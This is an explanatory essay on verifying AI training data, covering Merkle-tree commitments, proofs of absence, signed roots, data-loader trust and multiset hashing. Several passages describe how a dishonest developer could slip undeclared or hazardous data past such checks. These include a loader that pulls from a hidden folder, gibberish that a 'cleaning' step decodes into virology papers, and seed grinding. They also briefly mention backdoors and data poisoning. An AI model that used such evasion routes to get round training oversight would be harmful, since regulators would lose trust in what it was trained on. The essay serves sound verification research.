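# Proving that AI training used only approved datasets: what can be proved about membership and what cannot be proved about content

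## What would it mean to prove what an AI was trained on?

A proof of training data is a procedure by which an AI developer convinces an outsider which data produced a particular model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) formally defined the problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The outsiders they had in mind were customers, regulators, and rival governments that do not believe each other's accounts of their military AI.

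Hazardous biology is a demanding test case. A government might allow a developer to train only on an approved collection of text, from which someone has removed material that would help a reader make a dangerous pathogen. The developer then has to show both that training used only this collection and that the collection contains no such material. These claims need very different evidence, and much of the subject's difficulty comes from treating them as one.

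### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them, and training is the process that sets them. The developer starts with a corpus of documents such as web pages, books, papers and computer code. Software cuts each document into tokens, which are short units like a word or part of a word, and groups stretches of tokens into batches. At each step, the training program runs the model on the next batch, measures how badly it predicted the tokens that came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

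For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model by current standards, with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on batches of 491,520 tokens, or about 8.8 billion tokens in total. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, for a total of 18.

Each batch of training data changes a model's weights slightly, but training leaves no readable record of what the data was. Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the security startup Mithril Security, that nobody can inspect those weights the way a programmer inspects source code. Repeating the whole run would not settle the matter cleanly, because it costs as much as the original and the same code and data can yield different weights. Evidence of what the model was trained on therefore has to come from somewhere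 other than the finished model.

### Prover, verifier and the developer's word

In terms borrowed from cryptography, the developer making the claim is the prover and the outsider checking it is the verifier. Choi and colleagues require that a prover who reports the true data pass with high probability, and that one who reports any other dataset fail with high probability, whatever computationally feasible method it uses to cheat. They write the tolerated failure rates as δ₁ and δ₂, both far below one half. They also assume that the prover will lie only if it expects to go undetected, which seems a fair description of a company that could lose its licence. They present their own tools as heuristics, which do not provably meet these requirements.

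Disclosure rules now in force require much less, and they rely mainly on the developer's word. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models must fill in a public summary "in good faith", and under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the AI Office does not check whether specific content went into a model. The Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, but the statutory text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, does not require anyone to verify it. The law was still in force in late November 2026 while an appeals court considered a challenge from the AI company xAI, according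 to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

The developer's word carries some weight, because a European provider that breaches the summary rule risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a provider can be fined for lying only if someone can discover the lie, and Aguirre and Millet argue that no outsider could tell if a provider presented a false or partial training set.

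### Three claims about a billion documents

Suppose a developer offers a corpus of 2³⁰ documents, about 1.07 billion, and a regulator requires that it contain no hazardous biology. A person reading one document a minute without stopping would need roughly 2,000 years to read it all. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, one pass over the corpus takes about 2.2 million training steps at the batch size used in the GPT-2 experiment.

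Call the corpus D. The developer publishes its Merkle root r, a single short fingerprint that fixes every document in D. Let B(s) be the batch of examples at step s, and let C be a classifier, meaning a program that reads a document and returns a score for how hazardous it looks. The developer might then assert any of the following:

- Membership: every example used at every step lies in the corpus with root r. In notation, for every step s and every x in B(s), x ∈ D, where root(D) = r.
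- Classifier: the program C scores every document in the corpus below a threshold t. For every d ∈ D, C(d) < t.
- Content: no document in the corpus is hazardous. For every d ∈ D, not H(d), where H(d) means "d is hazardous".

The membership and classifier claims are relations between bytes and programs. You can decide whether a string x is in D by comparing strings. (Examples are pieces of documents in token form, so the comparison also needs a fixed rule for converting one into the other.) You can decide whether C(d) < t by running C on d and comparing two numbers. The classifier claim is definite even if C is a neural network that nobody understands and half of its training labels were wrong. If two verifiers disagree about it, they can run the same program on the same bytes with the same arithmetic and find out who made a mistake. Establishing such facts efficiently for a billion documents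 or millions of steps, against a prover who may want to cheat, is a hard engineering problem, but everyone agrees on what the developer has to establish.

The content claim has the same form as the classifier claim, but H, unlike C, is not a program. Nobody has written a formal definition that takes a document's bytes and returns "hazardous" or "not hazardous" in the sense that a biosecurity expert intends. A developer can define H(d) to mean that C(d) is at least t, but this makes the content claim provable only by turning it into the classifier claim. The developer still has not shown that the documents scoring below t are harmless, because that depends on biology and on what readers could do with a text, which hashing cannot establish.

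People who work on these systems sometimes treat proof of which data was used as proof of what that data contains. Aguirre and Millet describe a prototype that uses a security chip to tie a fine-tuned model (an existing model that a developer has trained further on a smaller dataset) to the hash of its fine-tuning data. They write that this lets a verifier attest that the fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour. But the hash only identifies the data, and somebody still has to examine the data to judge whether either claim is true. Aguirre and Millet come close to conceding this when they list the detection of poisoned datasets among the problems the project has yet to address.

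A regulator needs these claims in combination. Without membership, a clean corpus doesn't help, because the developer may have trained on something else. Membership and the classifier claim together establish only that no training example came from a document that C scored at t or above. Only membership and the content claim together establish what the regulator asked for, which is that the model's training included no hazardous biology.

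### Two things "membership" can mean

"Membership" can mean that training used a given document, or that it used nothing outside a given list. The claim above is about membership in the second, exclusive sense.

Choi and colleagues list proving inclusion and proving exclusivity among the goals a verifier might have. A copyright holder wants to know whether a model trained on a particular item. A regulator worried about cyber-exploit generation, for example, wants to know whether the training data included anything from a forbidden source beyond what the developer declared. To establish inclusion, a prover only needs to show one step s at which document d appears in B(s). To establish exclusivity, it has to account for every example at every step, because one undeclared example makes the claim false. Even a proof that all 2³⁰ documents went into training does not rule out another, undeclared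 document. Conversely, a run that skipped half of D still satisfies the membership claim. That would matter to a verifier checking that a developer had included required safety data, but not to one trying to keep pathogen data out.

The GPT-2 experiments show how much the two senses differ in practice. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly overfits to text it has just trained on. Its error on that text, relative to text held out of training, is lowest at the checkpoint immediately afterwards. A verifier who has a document can therefore test for this overfitting, but a verifier checking exclusivity does not know which documents to look for. The team simulated this by secretly adding data to one segment of a run, the stretch between two checkpoints. In some runs they added 50% more text from the declared source, and in others 5% of computer code from a different source. The overfitting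 test, applied to 1% of the declared data, did not detect the additions.

Other checks did catch these additions. The weights had moved suspiciously far during the altered segment, and retraining that segment on the declared data gave a visibly different result. But the team concedes that an attacker who adds a modest amount of data in a few segments would escape detection.

Their definition of success for the regulator's case also allows some undeclared data, because the test only has to rule out kn undeclared examples on top of n declared ones, for some fraction k. In a corpus of 2³⁰ documents, even k = 0.0001 leaves room for about 107,000 undeclared documents. That may be tolerable if the regulator is worried about the overall volume of training, but much less so if it wants to keep out hazardous biology, where the specialist literature could be fairly small. The membership claim stated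 above requires k = 0.

"Every step" also has to mean every step since the weights were randomly initialized. Otherwise, a developer could train a model on forbidden papers, start a new run from those weights, and truthfully say that each step of the new run used only D. For Choi and colleagues, whether a run began from an earlier model's weights is a separate thing to check. Fine-tuning creates the same gap if it happens after the developer has stopped keeping records for the proof.

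### Where this sits in the guaranteed-safe framework

Proving things about AI systems, as opposed to testing them, is the aim of a wider research programme. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing cannot give high assurance for dangerous systems, because testers can always miss a failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they note, and users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They propose that a safety guarantee should have three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it, with the uncertainty included. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. (Their verifier is a tool or procedure, whereas in the training-data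 literature the word names the party doing the checking.)

For the membership claim, the specification is the one-line formula above. The world model can be simple because it only has to describe the training machinery. It would include the assumptions that nobody can find two documents with the same hash and that the recorded batches are the ones that changed the weights. If the second assumption is false, the proof describes a run that never happened. The classifier claim needs an even simpler world model because it concerns only D and C.

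Unlike the membership claim, the content claim requires a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without one, we can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, not outcomes. A document is hazardous because of what somebody could do with it, so a specification that excludes hazardous documents needs a model of readers, of laboratories, and of what is already common knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They say a robust version of that rule would need a very detailed world model, and they call "harm" a vague predicate, with edge cases on which people disagree.

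They also rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked. The membership claim fits level 3, which covers hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. The classifier claim has the form of level 4, a logical statement that uses a neural network to represent a human concept. The content claim, as the regulator means it, would need something like level 6, where people write comprehensive safety properties by hand with considerable effort.

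One of their near-term proposals is DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A regulator could specify this with a list of forbidden genetic sequences, so it is again a relation between strings. There is no comparable list of every way to explain in English how to make a pathogen.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is their reply to the objection that the world is too complicated for any such model, which would make the content claim hopeless. The reply has some force for training data, because a developer who says that documents scoring below t are safe to train on is already relying on a view about who might use the model and what they could learn from it, even if no one has written that view down.

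Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what a system does, and they deliberately set aside how it was built. A certificate about training data fits their framework imperfectly because it covers only how the system was built. Even a full proof of the content claim would leave open whether a capable model could work out something dangerous from a billion harmless documents.

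## How does a hash fix a corpus, and what does it prove?

In the membership claim, the root r, which is short enough to print on one line, stands for the whole corpus. This works only if the developer cannot find a second corpus with the same root, which depends on the hash function used to compute r.

### Hash functions and collisions

A hash function is a program that turns a string of bytes of any length into a string of fixed length, called the input's hash. The same input always gives the same hash, so two people can check that they hold identical files by comparing hashes. One common hash function is SHA-256, which produces hashes of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. According to *System Password Security* (2025), the program pads the input, cuts it into blocks of 512 bits, and puts each block through 64 rounds of logical operations and additions, which scramble eight 32-bit numbers. It then joins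 the eight numbers to form the hash. In hexadecimal, the hash of the letter a begins ca978112 and the hash of the letter b begins 3e23e816.

There are infinitely many possible inputs but only 2²⁵⁶ hashes, so some pairs of inputs must share a hash. Such a pair is a collision, and a hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find one. The brute-force method is to hash about 2¹²⁸ strings and look for a match, which would take about 11 billion years at 10²¹ hashes a second. Cryptographers search for shortcuts by attacking weakened versions of the function. The collision attacks on SHA-256 published by mid-2026 worked only on versions with fewer than 40 of the 64 rounds.

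A developer who could find collisions could write a harmless document and a hazardous one with the same hash, get approval for a corpus containing the harmless one, and train on the hazardous one instead. Every later check of the hashes would pass. This attack is easier because the developer chooses both documents. If the approving authority had assembled the corpus itself, the developer would need a hazardous document whose hash matched one of 2³⁰ hashes it did not choose, and finding one by brute force would take about 2²²⁶ attempts.

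### A Merkle tree over four documents

A developer could fix every byte of the corpus by hashing it as one long string, but a verifier would then need the whole corpus to check one document. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in stages. In the following example with four documents, d₁ to d₄, H is the hash function and | means joining two strings end to end.

1. Hash each document: h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄). These are the leaves of the tree.
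2. Hash the leaves in pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁|h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃|h₄).
3. Hash the resulting pair: r = H(h₁₂|h₃₄). This is the root.

Suppose the developer wants to show a verifier who has only r that d₃ is in the corpus. The developer hands over d₃ and a Merkle path, which here consists of h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes H(d₃), appends h₄, and hashes the pair. It then puts h₁₂ in front of the result and hashes again. If the outcome equals r, the verifier accepts, without having seen d₁, d₂ or d₄. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) gives the general rule, in which the verifier starts from the leaf a₀, computes a₁ = H(a₀|b₀), a₂ = H(a₁|b₁) and so on, and compares the last result with the root. The b's are the hashes the prover supplies.

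To see why a developer can't forge a path, imagine that it produces one for a document that is not at that place in the tree. The false path and the true one both end in r. Follow them down from the root, and at some level the two inputs to H must differ while the outputs agree, which is a collision. So anyone who can forge a path can also find collisions. (Careful implementations put one tag in front of documents and another in front of pairs. Otherwise, somebody could present the 64 bytes h₁|h₂ as if they were a document.)

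Changing one character in any document changes the root. If d₄ is the single letter d and the developer changes it to e, its hash goes from 18ac3e73… to 3f79bb7b…. That changes h₃₄, which changes r, while h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₁₂ stay the same. Nobody can tell from the new root how large or important the edit was, because correcting a comma and adding a pathogen protocol both produce 32 bytes that look unrelated to the old ones. Swapping two different documents also changes the root, although some other kinds of hash don't depend on order.

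### Scaling to a billion documents

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of documents it can hold, so a corpus of 2³⁰ documents needs 30 levels above the leaves. A path has 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes, plus 30 bits marking whether each hash goes on the left or the right. The verifier computes 31 hashes. Doubling the corpus adds one 32-byte hash to each path.

The developer has to hash every byte of the corpus once, which takes little compute compared with training. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, hashed a one-terabyte file in 800 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. At four bytes per token and 1,000 tokens per document, the billion-document corpus would be about 4.3 terabytes and take about an hour to hash at that speed. Storing every hash in the tree would take another 69 gigabytes.

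The team also timed a more elaborate tree, which can prove that an entry is absent and can hide its entries. Building it over 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. They ran out of memory beyond that size, but they expect the method to handle billions of entries with disk storage.

A verifier that holds the entire corpus can rebuild the tree and compare roots, so it doesn't need paths. Paths are useful when the verifier checks only a sample or when the developer wants to keep most of the corpus private.

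### Proving that an exact document is absent

A path shows that a document is in the corpus. Showing that a document is not in the corpus takes more structure, because a developer's failure to produce a path doesn't prove that none exists. The usual solution is to sort the leaves.

Suppose the corpus is the four letters a, b, c and d, sorted by hash. The order is then d (18ac…), c (2e7d…), b (3e23…), a (ca97…). A regulator asks whether the letter e is in the corpus. Its hash begins 3f79, so it would fall between b and a. The developer supplies the paths for b and a, which show that they occupy the third and fourth places, so e is not in the corpus. In the billion-document corpus, the same kind of proof takes two paths, totalling 1,920 bytes.

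This argument assumes that the tree is sorted. A dishonest developer could put e at the front, out of order, and still point to b and a as neighbours. It could then produce both a valid path for e and a valid-looking proof that e is absent. The verifier can rule this out by checking the order of the whole list once. Meiklejohn and colleagues instead use a tree in which each entry's bits determine its position. Each branch point is labelled with the bits that all entries below it share. To prove that an entry is absent, the developer shows the branch point where the search for it ends. The entry matches the label there but neither of the two branches below. A verifier will not accept an entry stored anywhere other than its determined position, so the developer cannot use an out-of-order entry to prove both presence and absence.

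But the proof covers only one exact string of bytes. Suppose the regulator's copy of the letter a ends in an invisible line break, as text files often do. The hash of that file begins 8742, which also falls between the hashes of b and a. The developer can truthfully prove that the regulator's file is absent, even though one of the two neighbours it shows as evidence is the same text without the line break.

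Any reformatting also changes the hash, including a conversion from PDF or a change of quotation marks. The two sides can agree to strip out formatting before they hash, but this removes only the differences they anticipated, and it doesn't help with paraphrases. A good hash function gives similar inputs unrelated hashes, so changing one word of a protocol moves its hash to an unrelated part of the sorted list. Finding near-duplicates of hazardous text requires different tools, which have their own error rates.

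With the construction from Meiklejohn and colleagues, a company fine-tuning an image model can prove that a file somebody names is absent from its training data. They suggest the company could also prove it had added no new copyrighted images, but the construction doesn't support that broader claim, because re-saving a picture in another format usually makes a new file.

### What counts as a document

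The tree works the same way whatever its leaves contain, but their contents affect what the proofs can be used for. Whole documents suit an authority that reviews documents, but to check that a training example came from one of them, the verifier needs the full document and the exact rule for splitting it. Smaller chunks, such as paragraphs, let the developer disclose less at a time. But they make proofs of absence even more brittle, because the same text split at a different point gives different hashes.

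The developer could also use blocks of tokens as leaves, since the training program reads the data in that form. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens at once, so each batch of 491,520 tokens in the experiment described earlier would hold 480 such blocks. Cutting the billion-document corpus this way gives about 1.05 billion leaves, and a path still has 30 hashes. The paths for one training step would total about 461 kilobytes, roughly half the size of the batch at two bytes per token.

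Hashing blocks of tokens matches training most closely, but it ties the root to one tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A block may also contain the end of one document and the start of another. An authority's approval of a root over documents does not extend to a root over blocks. Someone has to rerun the conversion, or prove that it was correct, to show that the blocks came from the approved documents.

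### Hiding guessable documents

Every path reveals a few hashes of other material, and an outsider can use a hash to identify data that is easy to guess. Berghoff's claim that hashes from the tree's intermediate levels leak nothing about the data is too strong in such cases. Suppose d₄ is a form letter stating one patient's diagnosis, and an outsider knows everything in it except which of 5,000 diagnoses it gives. The path for d₃ includes h₄, so the outsider can hash all 5,000 versions of the letter and see which one matches h₄.

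The standard remedy is a salt, a random string that the developer hashes together with the document. The leaf becomes H(d₄, s₄), and an outsider who doesn't know s₄ can no longer test guesses. The developer reveals the salt only when it wants to prove something about that document. A 32-byte salt for every document in the corpus would take about 34 gigabytes.

Salting complicates proofs of absence, because a leaf's hash no longer determines where the document belongs. Meiklejohn and colleagues solve this with a verifiable random function. Only the holder of a secret key can compute it, its outputs look random to everyone else, and the key holder can prove that an output is correct. The function's output for a document determines that document's place in the tree. To prove that a document is absent, the developer proves where it would have to be and shows that the place is empty.

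The salts and secret key that provide this privacy also mean that a publisher needs the developer's cooperation each time it wants to check for its own files. With an unsalted list of leaf hashes, it could check without asking anyone.

### Putting a root on the record

A developer that keeps its root private can replace it later, or give different roots to different regulators. Publishing the root in an append-only public log prevents both, provided people check that the log's operator has not rewritten old entries or shown different versions to different readers. If the root appears in the log before training starts, the developer cannot have assembled the corpus afterwards to suit an investigation.

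Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, already runs such a log, called Rekor. A developer logs in with an account from a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that ties a temporary key to that account. The developer signs the software's hash with the key and submits the signature to Rekor, which returns a Merkle path showing that the entry is in the log's own tree.

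Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted this system to AI. The software they released signs the files of a finished model, and signing adds about half a second to the hashing time. Their tree for datasets is separate, and they imagine developers publishing its root with the model in a "bill of materials", a list of what went into the model. A developer could log a signed statement of that root in the same way, as a dated claim that a particular identity committed to a particular corpus. Adoption may be slow. They cite research showing that publishers of fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had adopted an earlier signing option.

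Sigstore follows the model of Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The logs can include bad certificates, but a website's owner can search them for any that nobody there requested. Public scrutiny works less well for training data, because nobody can recognise a bad corpus from its 32-byte root. A developer could also log many roots and later point to the most convenient one, so a regulator would want the developer to name a single root before training starts.

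### Who approves a root

A root becomes "approved" when an authority, such as a regulator, signs it. No calculation can show that a root is approved. The authority makes a digital signature by using a secret key to compute a short string from the root. Anyone can check that string with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. A sensible signature would cover the date, the purpose of the approval and the version of the filtering rules, as well as the root r.

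The signature shows that somebody with the authority's key endorsed those bytes, but not that anyone read the documents. Suppose officials read a random sample of 10,000 documents from the billion, which would take a week at one a minute without stopping. If 1,000 documents in the corpus were hazardous, the officials would have less than a 1% chance of seeing even one. In practice, an authority would have to rely mainly on software filters and on what it knew about the sources. Any mistake carries over into the proof, because a hazardous document that the authority missed still has a valid path to the approved root.

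Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed hash trees as part of a defence against poisoning attacks, in which someone plants training data to manipulate the model. Hash trees do not detect the planted data, and Berghoff judged the automatic detection methods available in 2020 unreliable against sophisticated attacks.

An authority cannot amend a root it has signed. If it discovers a hazardous document after approval, removing the document produces a new root, which needs a new signature. The old signature still passes verification, so the authority has to publish a list of withdrawn approvals or give every approval an expiry date.

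### The December 2026 cryptography statement

A regulator who accepts a path to an approved root assumes, among other things, that nobody can find collisions in the hash function or forge the authority's signature. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". This gave reason to re-examine both assumptions. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They add that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards set by the US standards agency NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

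The companies name no algorithm in the statement and do not mention hash functions, so it is not evidence that SHA-256 is weaker than people thought or that it is safe. A day later, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government had identified the affected standards. They also had not disclosed whether the findings break those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

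The official advice focuses on other parts of cryptography. On 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US agency that breaks codes and protects government systems, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It asked organisations to list the public-key algorithms and digital signatures they depend on, and its announcement does not mention hash functions either. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's plan for this move, which replaces older algorithms for digital signatures and for agreeing on secret keys. Governments were already planning the move because of quantum computers, so the advice is not evidence of a weakness in public-key methods, although it would be consistent with one.

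A week before the joint statement, Cook (2026) gave a reason in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* to expect hash functions to hold up better than public-key methods. Public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves have a lot of mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit. SHA-256 has little, and few people believe that mathematical breakthroughs threaten it. That is a reasonable prior, but it isn't evidence about findings that the companies have not published.

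If signatures did turn out to be the weak part, an attacker could forge the authority's approval of a different corpus without breaking the hash function. This matters for the logging scheme too, because Sigstore's default signature uses an elliptic curve. The authority could fix this by signing the same 32 bytes again with a post-quantum algorithm, and nobody would have to rehash any documents.

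The privacy features would be harder to protect against quantum computers. The verifiable random function that Meiklejohn and colleagues use relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, and a large quantum computer could compute them. An attacker with such a computer could work out the secret key from the public key, then use the secret key to test guesses against proofs the developer had already released.

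### From a corpus to a training run

Even if the hashes and signatures are sound, the root identifies a corpus but does not connect it to a model. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has this limit.

Besides the data, the leaves of Berghoff's tree record the model's design, its initial weights, the training algorithm, and a list of the records used at each step. One signed root then fixes the developer's whole account of the run, so the developer can't revise it later. The account might still have been false from the start. In the full version of Berghoff's check, the verifier tests it by repeating the entire run on the listed data and comparing the final weights. This works only if the same inputs always produce the same weights.

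## Why does the data loader have to be trusted?

Berghoff's tree records which data the developer says it used at each step. The approved root covers files on a disk, but the training program doesn't read those files directly. Software called the data loader reads them, converts them into tokens and feeds the tokens to the training program in batches. If the loader delivers anything other than the approved documents, the membership claim is false, even if every hash of the stored corpus is correct. Security engineers call a component trusted when nothing else checks it and its failure would break the whole guarantee, whether or not anyone has grounds to trust it. The loader is trusted in this sense by default.

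### From a file to a batch

Take one scientific paper of about 1,000 tokens from the billion-document corpus. On its way to the accelerator (the chip, usually a GPU, that does the arithmetic of training) it goes through roughly these steps:

1. The loader reads the paper's bytes from storage. A large corpus doesn't fit in main memory, so common software libraries leave it on disk and fetch each record only when the training program needs it.
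2. The loader decompresses the bytes.
3. It cleans the text, for example by removing web-page code and damaged characters.
4. The tokeniser replaces each stretch of text with a number from its vocabulary table.
5. The loader packs the tokens, which means joining documents end to end and cutting the result into equal blocks. If the blocks are 1,024 tokens long, a 1,000-token paper ends up split across two of them about 98% of the time.
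6. It shuffles the blocks. A pseudorandom number generator sets the order, and the number that starts the generator is the seed.
7. It groups the blocks into batches, 480 at a time in the GPT-2 setup, and sends each batch to the accelerator.

After these steps, nothing in the batch has a hash that appears in the Merkle tree over documents. The root therefore can't be used to check the tokens in the batch unless someone verifies every step between the documents and the batch.

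A dishonest developer could add one line to the loader so that every thousandth batch comes from a hidden folder. This would put about a billion undeclared tokens into one pass over the corpus, and all the Merkle paths would still verify. A subtler method would be to fill part of the corpus with apparently random characters that a "cleaning" step in the loader decodes into virology papers. The classifier C would probably score the random characters as harmless. Every training example would then come from an approved document that passed the filter, but the model would still learn virology.

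### The gap between checking and using

A verifier could hash the whole corpus just before training starts and compare the result with r. That takes about an hour for the billion documents, but training may last for weeks, and somebody could swap the files after the check. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Linux's storage-checking feature, dm-verity, has the same problem when it is set to save computing power by checking each block of data only the first time the machine reads it. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page warns that this setting detects offline tampering but misses tampering while the system is running. If a training run used this setting and went through its corpus twice, the second pass would not be checked.

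The gap closes if the whole dataset fits in memory that an attacker cannot reach. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which uses security hardware to sign statements about training, tried this with a small GPT-2 run on a collection of novels. Hashing the data once as it loaded took 2.3 seconds in a run of nearly seven hours. But the billion-document corpus takes up 4.3 terabytes, and the protected machine had only 128 gigabytes of memory.

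Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which program is running, can have the same gap. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) studies federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. It points out that a statement signed at start-up typically leaves out the data, so a participant could pass the start-up check and then skip the step that removes personal information. Its system instead signs a record of each data transformation, with hashes of the input, the code and the output. An auditor can link the records because each step's output hash has to match the next step's input hash. The system reduced training throughput by less than 12%. A similar chain could run from the approved files to the batches, although someone would still have to read the code behind each code hash to learn what that step does.

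### A specification for the loader

To verify a loader, we first have to say what it should do. Start with the simple case in which each training example is one whole document. Let d₁ to d_N be the documents under root r, let τ be the program that cleans and tokenises a document, let b be the batch size, and let π be the shuffled order that seed z produces. Then the batch at step s should be

B(s) = (τ(dᵢ) for i = π((s−1)b + 1), …, π(sb)), where root(d₁, …, d_N) = r.

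Suppose there are four documents, with two per batch, and the seed produces the order 3, 1, 4, 2. The first batch must be τ(d₃), τ(d₁) and the second τ(d₄), τ(d₂). A verifier can check the first batch by getting the Merkle paths for d₃ and d₁, running τ on both documents, and comparing the resulting tokens with those in the batch.

Packing complicates this. The examples are now blocks k₁ to k_M, cut from the joined tokens of all the documents, and the seed shuffles the blocks. To find out which documents block 700,000,000 came from, the verifier has to know the token length of every document before it. The two sides also have to settle details in the specification, such as what to do with leftover blocks. The billion-document corpus makes 1,048,576,000 blocks (ignoring separators), which fill 2,184,533 batches of 480 with 160 blocks left over.

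A root over token blocks is probably easier to use. Once the developer has proved the conversion from documents to blocks, the loader only has to deliver the right blocks in the right order. Chantasantitam and colleagues support the conversion with a signed statement that contains the hashes of a dataset before and after preprocessing.

The developer has to commit to everything in the formula, including the tokeniser and the seed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a single commitment for this:

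h = H(H(specification) | root(dataset) | root(W₀))

Here W₀ is the starting weights, and the specification includes the batch size and the shuffling seed. If the developer can commit to the seed after looking at the data, it can try millions of seeds and keep the one it likes best. This affects only the order of the data when a run covers the whole corpus, but when a run covers a tenth of the corpus, the seed also determines which tenth is used. Requiring the seed to be derived from the dataset's hash removes most of this freedom.

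### What stays in the trusted part

If nobody checks the individual batches, a verifier who relies on this specification is trusting:

- the loader's own code for reading, decompressing, cleaning and packing, which could put any text at all into a batch;
- the tokeniser, including its vocabulary table, which could turn approved text into different text by swapping the numbers for certain words;
- the sampler, which turns the seed into an order and could serve one document 10,000 times and another never;
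- the seed, which has to be the committed one.

It might be possible to formally prove the loader correct, using a computer-checked argument that the program meets its specification for every possible corpus and seed. The loader is a better candidate for this than most parts of an AI system because its job is deterministic and its specification is short. Such a proof would rule out bugs and back doors in the loader's code.

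Such a proof would cover only the program as written, so the verifier would still need evidence that this program ran, on an operating system and hardware that executed it faithfully. It would also cover nothing after the loader hands over the batch. The training program could discard that batch and use another, or add extra weight updates between steps. Finally, the proof would show only that the loader applies τ correctly. If τ includes a "cleaning" step that decodes gibberish into virology papers, a loader that applies it still meets its specification, so a person has to read τ and judge it. That is a reason to keep τ small, and perhaps to forbid it from outputting any text that is not already in the document.

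### Checking each block as it is read

The operating system can check data every time it reads it, so the storage system doesn't have to be trusted. Linux does this for whole storage volumes with dm-verity and for single files with fs-verity. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, enabling fs-verity makes a file read-only and builds a Merkle tree over its blocks, which are usually 4,096 bytes long. The kernel (the core of the operating system) then checks each block against the tree every time it fetches it from the disk, and returns an error if the data has been altered. Even malicious disk firmware can't change the contents unnoticed.

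How much verification slows reading depends on the order in which a program reads the data. One 4,096-byte block holds 128 hashes, so the tree is about 1/127 the size of the data, or 34 gigabytes for the billion-document corpus. The kernel keeps verified hashes in memory and climbs the tree only until it reaches one of them. When a program reads a file from start to finish, the bottom-level hash it needs is already in memory for 127 of every 128 blocks. Shuffled training reads at random, which is slower. The developer could store the blocks in shuffled order beforehand, but the shuffled file would have a new root, and somebody would have to show that it held the same blocks.

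So far, only local file systems have implemented fs-verity, but large training clusters often read from shared network storage. Enabling fs-verity also disables direct I/O, a faster way of reading that would bypass the check.

A bigger problem is that these tools protect a computer's owner from a tampered disk, but here the owner is the suspect. A developer that controls the machine can install a modified kernel that skips the check, so a verifier would need some way to establish which kernel was running. The check also ends once the bytes reach main memory, so decompression and all later steps must still be trusted.

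### A fingerprint that ignores order

Another approach is to let the loader read whatever it likes while keeping a running fingerprint of what it actually read. An ordinary running hash depends on the order of the records, so two seeds would give two different fingerprints for the same corpus. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, introduced a kind of hash that avoids this. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but the number of copies does. A multiset hash is incremental, because anyone can compute the hash of two collections together from their separate hashes:

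H(M ∪ M′) = H(M) + H(M′)

The plus sign stands for an operation that combines hashes. Chantasantitam and colleagues use multiplication modulo a large prime. Suppose three records hash to 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. The product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6. Reading the records in a different order also gives 6, but replacing the record that hashes to 5 with one that hashes to 2 gives 9. A real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, and finding a different collection with the same fingerprint is infeasible as long as discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

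Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes a version that uses addition instead. Each database row, together with its row number, hashes to a list of 16-bit numbers, and the fingerprint is the sum of these lists. If row 2 changes from "orange" to "peach", the fingerprint can be updated without rehashing the other rows, by subtracting the hash of (2, "orange") and adding the hash of (2, "peach").

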